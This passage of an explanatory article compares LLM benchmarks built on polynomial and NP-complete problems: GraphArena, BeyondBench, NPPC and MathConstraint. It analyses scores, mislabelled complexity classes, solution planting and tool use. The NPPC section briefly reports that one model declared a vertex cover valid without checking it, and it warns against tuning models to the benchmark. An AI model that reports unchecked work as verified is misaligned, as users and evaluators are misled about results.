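| Polynomial | Common neighbour | All nodes linked to both of two given nodes | Co-authors | 4–19 | 20–50 |
| Polynomial | Shortest distance | The path with the fewest steps between two nodes | Encyclopedia entries | 4–19 | 20–50 |
| Polynomial | Connected component | One node from each separate piece of the graph | Friendships | 4–14 | 15–30 |
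| Polynomial | Graph diameter | The longest of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes | Encyclopedia entries | 4–14 | 15–30 |
| NP-complete | Maximum clique | The largest group whose members all have links to one another | Co-authors | 4–14 | 15–30 |
| NP-complete | Maximum independent set | The largest group with no links inside it | Friendships | 4–14 | 15–30 |
| NP-complete | Minimum vertex cover | The smallest set of nodes that touches every edge | Friendships | 4–14 | 15–30 |
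| NP-complete | Maximum common subgraph | The largest structure that two molecules share | Molecules | 4–9 | 10–20 |
| NP-complete | Graph edit distance | The matching of two molecules' atoms that needs the fewest changes | Molecules | 4–9 | 10–20 |
| NP-complete | Travelling salesman | The shortest round trip through all the airports | Air routes | 4–9 | 10–20 |

There are 500 small and 500 large instances of each task, 10,000 in total. The prompt explains the task, gives one solved example and lists the nodes and edges by name, which can take up to 6,000 tokens.

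The tier names are imprecise, since all six "NP-complete" tasks are NP-hard optimisation problems. Tang and colleagues designed the tiers to differ in the skills they test as well as in complexity class. The polynomial tasks are meant to test whether a model can carry out a known procedure step by step, and the NP-complete ones whether it can analyse a problem and choose a suitable algorithm.

### Valid answers and best answers

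A model must give the path, group or matching itself, not just its length or size. A program then sorts the answer into one of four categories. An answer is correct if it obeys the task's rules and is as good as the optimum. It is suboptimal if it obeys the rules but a better one exists, and hallucinatory if it is in the right format but breaks the rules, for example by using an edge that isn't in the graph. If the program finds no readable answer, it classes the answer as missing.

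Tang and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a maximum clique instance whose largest clique has four authors. DeepSeek-V2 found it, while GPT-4o found a clique of three, which is valid but suboptimal. Llama3-8b named four authors who do not form a clique, but a benchmark that graded only the clique's size would have marked its answer of 4 correct.

They tested ten models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaging their results over the ten gives the following picture, where "valid" covers both correct and suboptimal answers:

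| Tier and size | Correct | Valid | Share of valid answers that were optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, small | 56.4% | 67.8% | 83% |
| NP-complete, small | 31.5% | 69.1% | 46% |
| Polynomial, large | 31.3% | 45.3% | 69% |
| NP-complete, large | 3.5% | 38.8% | 9% |

On small graphs, the models gave valid answers about equally often in both tiers. The entire 25-percentage-point gap in correct answers comes from answers that were valid but not the best. This fits the theory fairly well. To give a valid answer, a model has to read the edges accurately and follow the rules, which is not much harder in one class than in the other. Finding the best answer requires a search, which grows very fast in the NP-hard problems.

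Valid answers are easy to produce, though. Any two linked co-authors form a clique, and the set of all nodes is a vertex cover. In the travelling salesman task, every pair of airports has a distance, so any list that names each airport once is a valid tour. A program that always gave such trivial answers would have beaten every model on validity in the NP-complete tier but found few optima on large graphs.

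A right-or-wrong score also hides differences between models. With the benchmark's standard prompt, GPT-4o gave valid tours for 87% of the large travelling salesman instances, and none of them was the shortest. GPT-4o-mini also found no shortest tours. Both models therefore score zero. Tang and colleagues also compared the models with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step. GPT-4o did at least as well as the greedy algorithm on 23% of the large instances, and GPT-4o-mini on 0.6%. (The comparison probably comes from a separate run, because in it GPT-4o beat a random tour on 95% of instances, which is impossible with only 87% valid tours.)

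Requiring a full solution can also reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which take a graph directly as input, to predict only the final number. The best network answered 25.8% of the large NP-complete instances correctly, compared with 7.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to produce the solutions. Tang and colleagues suspect that the networks estimated the number from patterns in the graph.

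### Where the tiers cross

Averages make the polynomial tier look uniformly easier, but the scores for individual tasks overlap. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, list accuracy on nine of the ten tasks, leaving out graph edit distance:

| Tier | Task | GPT-4o-mini, small | GPT-4o-mini, large | DeepSeek-V3, small | DeepSeek-V3, large |
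|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | Common neighbour | 88.4% | 77.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Polynomial | Shortest distance | 71.2% | 42.6% | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| Polynomial | Connected component | 82.6% | 24.6% | 100.0% | 93.2% |
| Polynomial | Graph diameter | 33.4% | 1.6% | 85.0% | 44.8% |
| NP-complete | Maximum clique | 53.2% | 6.4% | 75.4% | 29.0% |
| NP-complete | Maximum independent set | 42.8% | 1.4% | 64.2% | 30.4% |
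| NP-complete | Minimum vertex cover | 29.4% | 7.4% | 36.6% | 12.0% |
| NP-complete | Maximum common subgraph | 48.6% | 1.2% | 54.4% | 1.2% |
| NP-complete | Travelling salesman | 31.8% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's scores on the four polynomial tasks average 68.9% on small graphs and 36.6% on large ones, matching the tier scores in GraphArena.

GPT-4o-mini did worse on graph diameter than on maximum clique at both sizes, although diameter is in P. The two tasks use the same size ranges and their graphs have about 13 nodes on average, so the number of nodes cannot explain the reversal. The clique graphs even have more edges, 39 on average against 22. The diameter of a 30-node graph is the longest of the shortest paths between 435 pairs of nodes. A computer finds it quickly by searching outwards from each node, but a model that works in text has to write out much of that search or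 do it internally without mistakes. In a small network, the model may find the largest group of mutual co-authors after a few comparisons.

The tiers were separate for DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, whose lowest polynomial score was above its highest NP-complete score at each size. They overlapped again for Llama-GT, the most accurate model in Hu and colleagues' comparison among those that reason in words instead of writing code. On large graphs it scored 60.0% on diameter, 63.4% on maximum clique, 74.4% on vertex cover and 90.0% on independent set. So the tiers do not simply separate as models improve.

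The independent set task also shows that instances of an NP-hard problem can be easy. None of the ten models in GraphArena beat the greedy algorithm on more than 0.4% of the small instances, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with it on 68%. A model that found the optimum would have beaten the greedy algorithm whenever the algorithm missed it, so the algorithm, which runs in polynomial time, must have solved nearly all the small instances that any model solved.

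### How much comes from size and how much from class

Tang and colleagues report that accuracy declines both as graphs grow and as tasks move from P to NP. Averaged over their ten models, accuracy falls from 56.4% on small polynomial instances to about 31% either when the graphs become large or when the tasks become NP-complete.

This is not a clean comparison, because "small" and "large" mean different things for different tasks. Tang and colleagues chose the sizes according to each problem's complexity, so a "large" travelling salesman instance has 10 to 20 nodes and a "large" shortest distance instance has 20 to 50. Five tasks do share the same ranges: connected component and diameter in P, and clique, independent set and vertex cover in the NP-complete tier. Their average scores are:

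| Model | Polynomial, small | Polynomial, large | NP-complete, small | NP-complete, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.0% | 13.1% | 41.8% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.5% | 69.0% | 58.7% | 23.8% |

Graph size affected GPT-4o-mini's accuracy more than complexity tier did, while tier mattered more for DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model. From small to large graphs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell 45 points on the polynomial tasks and 37 on the NP-complete ones. The difference between the tiers was only 16 points on small graphs and 8 on large ones, where its accuracy was already low. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell 24 points on the polynomial tasks and 35 on the NP-complete ones, and the difference between the tiers was 34 points on small graphs and 45 on large ones.

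Even these figures don't isolate the effect of class, because each average covers only two or three tasks. GPT-4o-mini's scores on connected component and diameter, two tasks in the same class and size range, differ by 49 points on small graphs, which is three times the difference between the tiers.

The sharpest contrast in DeepSeek-V3's scores is between the travelling salesman problem, where accuracy fell from 37.0% to 2.0%, and shortest distance, where it fell only from 98.8% to 94.2%. The travelling salesman graphs are smaller and their prompts are shorter, averaging about 1,800 characters compared with 5,600 for shortest distance, so neither graph size nor prompt length can explain the contrast. The rapid growth in the number of possible tours is a plausible cause. However, the tasks also differ in ways that would remain even if both problems were in P. The travelling salesman task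 requires the model to add up distances and name every airport in its answer, whereas a shortest path is often only a few names long and the model just counts steps.

Tang and colleagues also ran two experiments that kept the task and size the same. In the first, they gave GPT-4o small travelling salesman instances in three formats. It found the shortest tour for 52.2% of them when the prompt listed the edges one by one, 31.8% when it gave a matrix, and 28.8% when it listed each node's neighbours. In the second, they compared real graphs with random ones of similar size. On small instances of the common neighbour task, GPT-4o scored 77.8% on real graphs and 98.6% on random ones. Replacing the edge list with either other format, or random graphs with real ones, lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, compared with the 30 points between GPT-4o's scores on the two tiers at small sizes.

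GraphArena's instances are also too small for NP-hardness to be much of an obstacle to a computer. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini design and code an algorithm, its score on the large travelling salesman instances rose from zero to 95.2%. The algorithm stores the best partial route for each set of airports visited so far. It takes exponential time, but 20 airports require about 400 million steps, which is manageable.

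More recent graph benchmarks include polynomial problems that most models fail. One task in *GTA* (2026), minimum-cost maximum flow, is to send as much as possible through a network at the lowest cost. Algorithms solve it in polynomial time, yet the tested models averaged below 1% on dense graphs with each of the four text formats used for prompts. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored 60% on counting the nodes reachable from a given starting point, which requires only a simple search. The model ran at low reasoning effort, so more thinking might have helped.

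### BeyondBench's three suites

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is designed mainly to prevent models from scoring well by remembering questions. Its programs generate new instances from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities per task and compute every acceptable answer, so a model does not lose marks for giving a correct solution other than the expected one.

| Suite | Tasks | Variations | Complexity label | Examples |
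|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29 | – | Polynomial, at most n² | Sums, medians, counting, sorting |
| Medium | 5 | 49 | Exponential or factorial, 2ⁿ to n! | Continuing Fibonacci, geometric or prime sequences |
| Hard | 10 | 68 | NP-complete | Satisfiability, graph colouring, Sudoku, Tower of Hanoi |

Open-source models received 1,000 instances of each task variation, and proprietary models received 100. The programs also adjust instance size to the amount of text a model may generate. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 12 tokens a move, eight disks need 3,060 tokens for the answer alone. Srivastava and colleagues treat eight disks as a safe maximum for a model limited to 32,000 tokens.

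Several of the complexity labels are wrong. Srivastava and colleagues justify the exponential label of the medium suite partly by the exponential growth of Fibonacci numbers, but the number of additions needed to compute them grows only linearly. The hundredth Fibonacci number has 21 digits, and computing it from the first two takes 98 additions.

Matrix chain multiplication, which is in the hard suite, is in P. The task is to find the order of multiplying a sequence of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications, and BeyondBench checks the answers with a polynomial-time algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi is not NP-complete either. A solution always exists, so there is no yes-or-no question to decide, and a simple rule gives every move. Solving the puzzle takes exponential time only because the solution is exponentially long.

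Other tasks are labeled with the correct complexity class, but their instances are tiny. The satisfiability formulas have three to eight variables, so each has at most 256 combinations of true and false.

### Scores with and without tools

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, 85 of them open-source. Nearly all did best on the easy suite and worst on the hard one. The exceptions in the main ranking are two small models, SmolLM2 and SmolLM3, which did worst on the medium suite. SmolLM2 gave answers in the required format to only 9% of the medium questions, so its low score is weak evidence of their difficulty.

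| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with tools | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, with tools | 96.1% | 80.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, no tools | 58.3% | 33.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, main ranking | 89.4% | 77.3% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | 82.4% | 58.7% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |
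| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8% | 46.5% | 27.2% |

The main ranking mixes models that could use tools with models that could not. Srivastava and colleagues state that the GPT-5 scores include tools. The Gemini 2.5 Pro score of 56.21% on the hard suite probably does too, since the model scored 56.4% when it could run code and 42.1% without tools. On equal terms, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-source model, may have done better than either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard suite.

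Without tools, GPT-5 scored an average of 17 percentage points lower across the three suites, and GPT-5-nano scored 44 points lower. Tools raised GPT-5-nano's score by 48 points on the hard suite, but also by 38 on the easy suite, where the tasks are sums, counts and sorting. This suggests that the benefit of tools was not mainly in the exponential searches of NP-complete problems. Without tools, GPT-5-nano was evidently making mistakes in long but simple calculations, which would also lower its score on the hard suite, whatever the class of the problem.

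Marking errors may account for part of the drop in scores between the easy and medium suites. On the medium suite, most models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-5, followed the required format in exactly 92.00% of their answers. Such different models are unlikely to share a failure rate by chance, so the marking program probably failed to match answers to the format on the same group of questions each time. If it also marked those answers wrong, every model lost up to 8 points for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

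### Different tasks in every suite

No task appears in more than one BeyondBench suite, so the kind of work changes along with the difficulty label. An easy question gives a list of numbers and asks for one result. A medium question asks for the rule behind a sequence. Many hard questions are puzzles whose answers have many parts, all of which must be right. GPT-5's answers also get longer, averaging about 1,000 tokens on the easy suite, 2,300 on the medium one and 4,500 on the hard one. Prompts do not necessarily get longer, since an easy question can list 64 numbers while a Tower of Hanoi question only has to describe the disks and pegs.

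Srivastava and colleagues conclude that performance drops sharply as complexity rises from polynomial to exponential. The change in accuracy with size within a single task is better evidence, because so much else differs between the suites. They found that accuracy often collapses at a certain size. Models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six disks and on matrix chains with up to seven to ten matrices, but beyond those sizes their accuracy fell to almost zero. Sudoku accuracy dropped from 80–90% on 4×4 grids to below 10% on 9×9 grids.

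Two of these three collapses happened on tasks that are not NP-complete. For ten matrices, the standard algorithm compares only 165 ways of splitting the chain, but it has to look up earlier results repeatedly in a table. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model has to keep track of every disk's position. With seven disks, which take 127 moves, ordinary models typically made an error at about move 23 and reasoning models at about move 89. Both problems require a long series of dependent steps, and one error makes the answer wrong.

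Graph colouring, whose decision version really is NP-complete, held up much better. GPT-OSS solved all the instances with 12 vertices and 77% of those with 40. On cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which letters stand for the digits of a sum, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words grew longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the extra structure in larger puzzles may help a solver.

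## NPPC, which uses only NP-complete problems

GraphArena and BeyondBench change the task whenever they change the complexity class, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. All 25 problems in the Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge (NPPC), which Yang and colleagues released in April 2025, are NP-complete, and difficulty rises only through the size and settings of the instances. The results therefore show how much difficulty can vary within one class.

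Yang and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would stay difficult as models improved. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, had risen from 7.0% to 64.6% in eight months, and they expected scores on other fixed sets of questions to rise too. They planned to keep their benchmark difficult by generating ever larger instances, which requires a program that can check answers of any size.

### Why the other tiers went

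Yang and colleagues left out problems in P because a model that can run code can solve them by writing and running a known algorithm. They left out NP-hard optimisation problems because a program may not be able to confirm quickly that an answer is the best one. NP-complete problems seemed to avoid both difficulties because their solutions can be checked quickly and no fast algorithm for finding them is known.

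The point about checking is sound, but it excludes less than it seems to. NPPC keeps the travelling salesman problem by setting a length limit and asking for any tour within it. A binary search over the limit can find the shortest tour by repeating this question, so the shortest-tour version that NPPC leaves out is not much harder.

NPPC also uses only instances that have a solution, because only yes-answers are sure to have certificates. It therefore never tests whether a model can recognise that an instance has no solution.

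### Twenty-five problems

NPPC has 12 core problems, for which Yang and colleagues report results, and 13 extension problems, such as clique and subset sum. Most have ten difficulty levels, and a few of the extension problems have more. These are the core problems:

| Problem | What the model must find | Level 1 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | Values that make every clause true | 5 variables, 5 clauses | 80 variables, 80 clauses |
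| Vertex cover | A limited number of nodes that touch every edge | 4 nodes | 40 nodes |
| 3-dimensional matching | Triples that use every element exactly once | 4 elements per set | 60 elements per set |
| Travelling salesman | A tour within a length limit | 5 cities | 40 cities |
| Hamiltonian cycle | A round trip along existing edges through every node | 5 nodes | 30 nodes |
| Graph 3-colouring | A colouring with three colours | 5 nodes, 8 edges | 30 nodes, 80 edges |
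| Bin packing | A way to pack items without overfilling any bin | 10 items, 3 bins | 100 items, 10 bins |
| Maximum leaf spanning tree | A tree through all nodes with enough end points | 5 nodes | 100 nodes |
| Quadratic Diophantine equations | Positive whole numbers x and y with ax² + by = c | Range 1–50 | Range 1–200,000 |
| Minimum sum of squares | Groups of numbers whose squared totals add up to no more than a limit | 10 numbers, 5 groups | 300 numbers, 3 groups |
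| Shortest common superstring | One string, within a length limit, that contains all the given strings | Up to 10 strings | Hundreds of strings |
| Bandwidth | An order of the nodes that keeps joined nodes close together | 3 nodes | 8 nodes |

The model must produce a solution, because it could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Every instance therefore needs to have a solution, and generators usually build one in. *SAT Solvers*, a computer science course page from Ursinus College, does this for Hamiltonian cycles by joining the nodes into a cycle in random order and then adding edges to hide it.

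### One 3-SAT instance from start to finish

A level-1 instance of 3-SAT has five variables and five clauses. To plant a solution, a generator first chooses a value for each variable, say true, false, true, true, false for x₁ to x₅. It then draws clauses at random, each with three different variables, any of which may have a "not" in front. It keeps a clause only if the hidden values make it true. If it draws "not x₁ or x₂ or x₅", for instance, all three terms are false under the hidden values, so it throws the clause away and draws another. It might end up with these five:

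1. x₁ or not x₃ or x₄
2. x₂ or x₃ or not x₅
3. not x₁ or not x₂ or x₅
4. not x₃ or x₄ or not x₅
5. x₁ or not x₂ or not x₄

The prompt contains a description of the problem, one solved example, the instance, and instructions to reason step by step and put the answer in a labelled field. Suppose the model answers true, false, false, true, false. This differs from the hidden solution at x₃, but the verifier doesn't compare the two. It checks that there are five values and that each clause has a true term. It finds x₁ in clause 1, "not x₅" in clause 2, "not x₂" in clause 3, "not x₃" in clause 4 and x₁ in clause 5, so it accepts the answer. If the model had also made x₂ true, clause 3 would have had no true term, and the verifier would have rejected the answer and recorded the reason.

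Fourteen of the 32 possible answers to this instance are correct, so a random guess would succeed 44% of the time. Planting guarantees that an instance has at least one solution, but it often has many.

Planting can also leave clues to the hidden solution. A clause's three terms can be true or false in eight combinations, and the generator rejects only the one in which all three are false. The other seven combinations contain 21 terms, of which 12, or 57%, are true under the hidden values. A variable that appears more often without "not" than with it is therefore more likely to be true in the hidden solution. In the example, giving each variable the value that makes most of its terms true produces true, false, false, true, false, which is the correct answer above. The clue becomes stronger with more clauses per variable, although a generator can cancel it by drawing some combinations more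 often than others.

At level 10, a formula has 80 variables and therefore about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible answers. But it has only 80 clauses, far fewer than a random formula of this size needs to be hard. A random guess satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8 and satisfies all 80 about once in 43,600 tries. A program that only guessed and checked would solve a typical level-10 instance in about a second.

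By the same calculation, guessing would succeed on about 3.5% of the instances at level 4 and 1.8% at level 5. GPT-4o-mini scored 8% and 2%, so by level 5 it did no better than chance.

NPPC's list of problems also mistakenly defines a 3-SAT clause as three terms joined by "and" instead of "or". That version would be in P, because each clause would fix the values of its three variables and a program would only have to check for contradictions. The paper does not show whether the prompts repeat this definition, but several models scored 94% or more at level 1, so they were probably solving the usual version.

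### What the models of early 2025 scored

Yang and colleagues tested ten models on 90 instances at each level of each core problem, in three batches of 30. Each model answered 10,800 questions, which cost $10 for GPT-4o-mini and $522 for o3-mini. With 90 instances, a score near 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Accuracy generally fell as the levels rose. The table gives scores for three of the strongest models on ten of the core problems:

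| Problem | DeepSeek-R1, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1, level 10 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, level 5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, level 10 | o3-mini, level 5 | o3-mini, level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% | 82% | 12% |
| Vertex cover | 91% | 6% | 53% | 4% | 59% | 7% |
| 3-dimensional matching | 93% | 2% | 21% | 0% | 57% | 20% |
| Travelling salesman | 87% | 0% | 86% | 6% | 31% | 7% |
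| Graph 3-colouring | 88% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 78% | 29% |
| Maximum leaf spanning tree | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 42% | 9% |
| Quadratic Diophantine equations | 82% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 81% | 13% |
| Minimum sum of squares | 47% | 2% | 79% | 14% | 52% | 18% |
| Shortest common superstring | 80% | 13% | 68% | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Bandwidth | 83% | 7% | 78% | 2% | 72% | 8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that NPPC can push advanced models' scores below 10%. That is roughly right for most models, but o3-mini scored above 10% at level 10 on seven of the twelve core problems, including 22% on Hamiltonian cycle and 28% on bin packing.

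The ranking of the models depends heavily on the problem. At level 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 on the travelling salesman problem and beat it easily on spanning trees, but it solved only 9% of the colouring instances, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1. A language model's skill at one of these problems evidently doesn't transfer to the others, even though reductions would turn a fast algorithm for any one of them into fast algorithms for all the rest.

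Claude's 74% on shortest common superstring is the largest exception to the general collapse. Yang and colleagues credit its handling of long inputs, since the level-10 prompts exceed 50,000 tokens. Planting may have helped too. The given strings together total tens of thousands of characters, while the answer has at most a few hundred, so the strings must overlap a great deal, which would help a model that is good at finding matching passages. Claude's score rose from 51% at level 4 to 88% at level 8.

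On bandwidth, all the models did about equally well. GPT-4o-mini scored 78% at level 5, close to DeepSeek-R1's 83%, although on 3-SAT the gap between them was 95 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the problem was unfamiliar to all the models. But it is surprising that a reasoning model would fail on more than 90% of graphs with eight nodes, and a simpler explanation may be that many of the instances had no solution, despite the generator's guarantee. At level 10, a valid order has no edge between nodes more than two places apart. If a graph joined each pair of nodes with probability one half, only about one order in 33,000 would be valid, and eight nodes have just 40,320 orders. Many such graphs would have no valid order, which would limit every model to a similar score.

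Yang and colleagues limited the two models they ran on their own machines, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, to 7,500 tokens. QwQ-32B used its whole budget on 64.5% of questions. DeepSeek-R1, which had no such limit, typically used 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on the 3-SAT instances it solved. The budget may therefore explain some of the difference between these models, although raising QwQ-32B's limit to 32,768 tokens did not help it much.

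For the strongest models, the number of tokens first rose with difficulty and then fell. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests why. On hard instances it sometimes stopped searching and gave "an educated guess", or wrote that checking every edge would take too long. On one vertex cover instance it tried to adapt the answer from the solved example, though the graph was different. It also made mistakes when counting long lists item by item. Claude's reasoning was shorter, and in one case it picked nodes with many edges and declared the cover valid without checking it. Many of these failures come from stopping early, skipping checks or miscounting, which would also hurt a model on a long problem in P.

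### Levels set by model scores

NPPC's levels are meant to run from above 90% success at level 1 to below 10% at level 10. Yang and colleagues first chose settings such as the number of nodes by hand, then adjusted the scale using scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which are also among the ten models in the results. The low scores at the top level are therefore partly a result of how the levels were set.

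In an appendix, Yang and colleagues deny that this is circular. They say that people decide what makes an instance harder, and that model scores are used only to order settings too similar for people to rank and to rule out ranges where every model scores 0% or 100%. In their example, anyone can tell that an instance with 100 variables and 100 clauses is harder than one with five of each, but not whether one with five variables and four clauses is harder than one with four variables and five clauses.

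This is a fair defence of the ordering. For most problems the sizes increase steadily, and a 40-city tour is clearly harder to find than a five-city one, whatever the models score. But the defence does not support the claim about the top level, because the choice of range also determines how low the scores go. Yang and colleagues note, for example, that they stopped making the superstring problem harder because every model except Claude had fallen below about 10%. The exceptions in the level-10 column above are consistent with this. The scores of 20% or more belong to o3-mini and Claude, which were not used to set the scale, while DeepSeek-R1, which was, scores at most 13%.

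Difficulty also changes unevenly from level to level. On bin packing, o3-mini's accuracy fell to 17% at level 8 and then rose to 42% at level 9. Both levels have 80 items, but level 8 has five bins of capacity 50 and level 9 has ten bins of capacity 30. In vertex cover, the cover may contain 5 of 16 nodes at level 4 and 10 of 20 at level 5. This change multiplies the number of possible covers by 42, and QwQ-32B's accuracy dropped from 50% to zero.

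Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no single principle for setting difficulty across NP-complete problems. The problems differ in how they represent constraints and in how gradually they get harder, and no theory predicts the largest instance a language model can handle. They also chose not to measure difficulty by a conventional solver's running time, because an instance that is hard for a solver may not be hard for a model. As a result, level 10 has eight nodes in the bandwidth problem and 100 in the maximum leaf spanning tree problem. If complexity class were a good guide to difficulty for these models, problems in the same class would not need such different sizes to produce similar scores.

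### The same instances with a code tool

Yang and colleagues expected tools to raise scores on NPPC, but did not test this. They argue that tools cannot defeat the benchmark because no tool removes the exponential worst case of NP-complete problems. The argument applies to the problems in general, but a short program can solve many of NPPC's hardest instances:

| Problem at its highest level | Method | Work needed |
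|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, 80 variables and 80 clauses | Guess values and check them | About 43,600 guesses |
| Vertex cover, 20 of 40 nodes | Find an uncovered edge and try each of its ends in turn | About 1 million combinations |
| Bandwidth, 8 nodes | Try every order | 40,320 orders |
| Partition, 80 numbers up to 800 | List the totals that the numbers can reach | About 2.6 million steps |
| Subset sum, 600 numbers up to 2,000 | List the totals that the numbers can reach | About 720 million steps |

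In partition, the task is to split numbers into two groups with equal totals, and in subset sum it is to choose numbers that add up to a target. Both are easy here because the numbers are small enough for a computer to list the possible totals. If they had hundreds of digits, that list would be far too long for any computer.

Other NPPC problems need more advanced methods, which standard software provides. SAT solvers assign values one at a time and learn a new clause from each contradiction, so they avoid repeating mistakes. Integer-programming solvers calculate how good the solutions in a group could be, which lets them discard whole groups at once. Both kinds routinely solve instances far larger than NPPC's, though they fail on some small ones. The reason for leaving out P therefore also applies to much of NPPC. Yang and colleagues could generate instances that are hard for a solver, but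 for most problems, a model working only in text would have no hope of solving them.

A later benchmark, *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 329 generated instances of 39 kinds of combinatorial problem, including graph colouring, maximum clique and placing queens on a chessboard. A conventional solver first determined whether each instance had a solution, so the benchmark could include impossible instances, which make up 30.7% of the total. The model must either give a solution, which a program verifies, or state that none exists. In half of the runs, the model could write and run Python code with access to SAT solvers, for up to eight rounds.

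| Model | No tools | With code and solvers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |

Tools raised average accuracy from 39% to 59% across the twelve models Pati and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, probably because it ran without extended thinking and so had the most to gain from handing the search to a solver. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse with tools. A model using the solver still has to translate the question into a form the solver accepts, within a limited number of rounds. When Pati and colleagues replayed the recorded runs with only four rounds, accuracy fell by up to 37 percentage points.

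The reference solver had already settled every instance, so the remaining errors are weak evidence about the limits of computation. They are more likely to come from faulty translations or from running out of rounds or time. MathConstraint also admits an instance only if at least one leading model fails on it, which partly explains the low scores without tools.

MathConstraint supports NPPC's requirement of full solutions. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly judged whether a solution existed in 72.0% of cases but gave a fully correct answer in only 18.5%. A program that always answered "no solution" would have scored 30.7%.

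### Endless difficulty after October 2026

Yang and colleagues claim that NPPC's instances can always get harder because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with instance size. This growth is not enough on its own, since the number of routes between two places on a map can also grow exponentially, yet finding the shortest one is in P. The claim also depends on the assumption that no algorithm can avoid most of the search.

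The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a precise version of this assumption. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant above zero. If c were 0.1, ten more variables would double this minimum. Under the strong version, as clauses are allowed more terms, no algorithm can stay substantially below the 2ⁿ steps of trying every assignment.

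Both hypotheses are false. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm solves satisfiability for any fixed number of terms per clause, and the main factor in its running time is 2 raised to a constant multiple of n × log log n / √(log n). The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found this algorithm in 14 million tokens of output without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than determining whether one exists.

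The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, it equals 1 when n is 65,536 and does not fall to one half until n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the clause-learning method that SAT solvers already use.

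The refutation therefore doesn't change how hard any NPPC instance is, but it does weaken the theory behind the promise. Theorists had used the hypothesis to show, for instance, that finding the largest clique takes exponential time, and that argument no longer works. The promise now rests on the unproved belief that P differs from NP. If that is right, every polynomial-time algorithm will still fail on some instances, but NPPC's generators may not produce such instances, and they may not fit into a prompt.

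FormulaOne, a 2025 benchmark in which models design algorithms for problems on graphs, relied more directly on the strong hypothesis. It tied many of its problems to that hypothesis, so a large improvement on the known algorithms would have been a theoretical breakthrough. This no longer follows, because the hypothesis has been disproved. However, the disproof does not in itself produce faster algorithms for FormulaOne's problems, and a program that passed or failed its tests before October 2026 would still get the same result.

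A task can become endlessly harder for a model without tools even if none of these hypotheses is true, as shown by the collapse on BeyondBench's matrix chains, a problem in P. Almost any task that requires more steps as it grows will eventually become too long for a model to write out without a mistake.

### Generators as a source of training data

A program that can produce unlimited instances and check the answers is also useful for training. That is the aim of *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which criticises NPHardEval and NPPC for focusing mainly on evaluation. It aims to make models better at optimisation, so it includes the NP-hard problems that NPPC left out. The difficulty of proving an answer optimal matters less in training, because a program can easily compare the lengths of two valid tours and reward the shorter one.

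Scores on benchmarks like NPPC are harder to interpret when a model has trained on problems from the same generator. Even if the test instances are new, the model may have practised on thousands of similar ones. Yang and colleagues warn that developers could tune a model to NPPC without improving its reasoning elsewhere, and advise against training narrowly for the benchmark.

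## Random 3-SAT and differences in difficulty within one class

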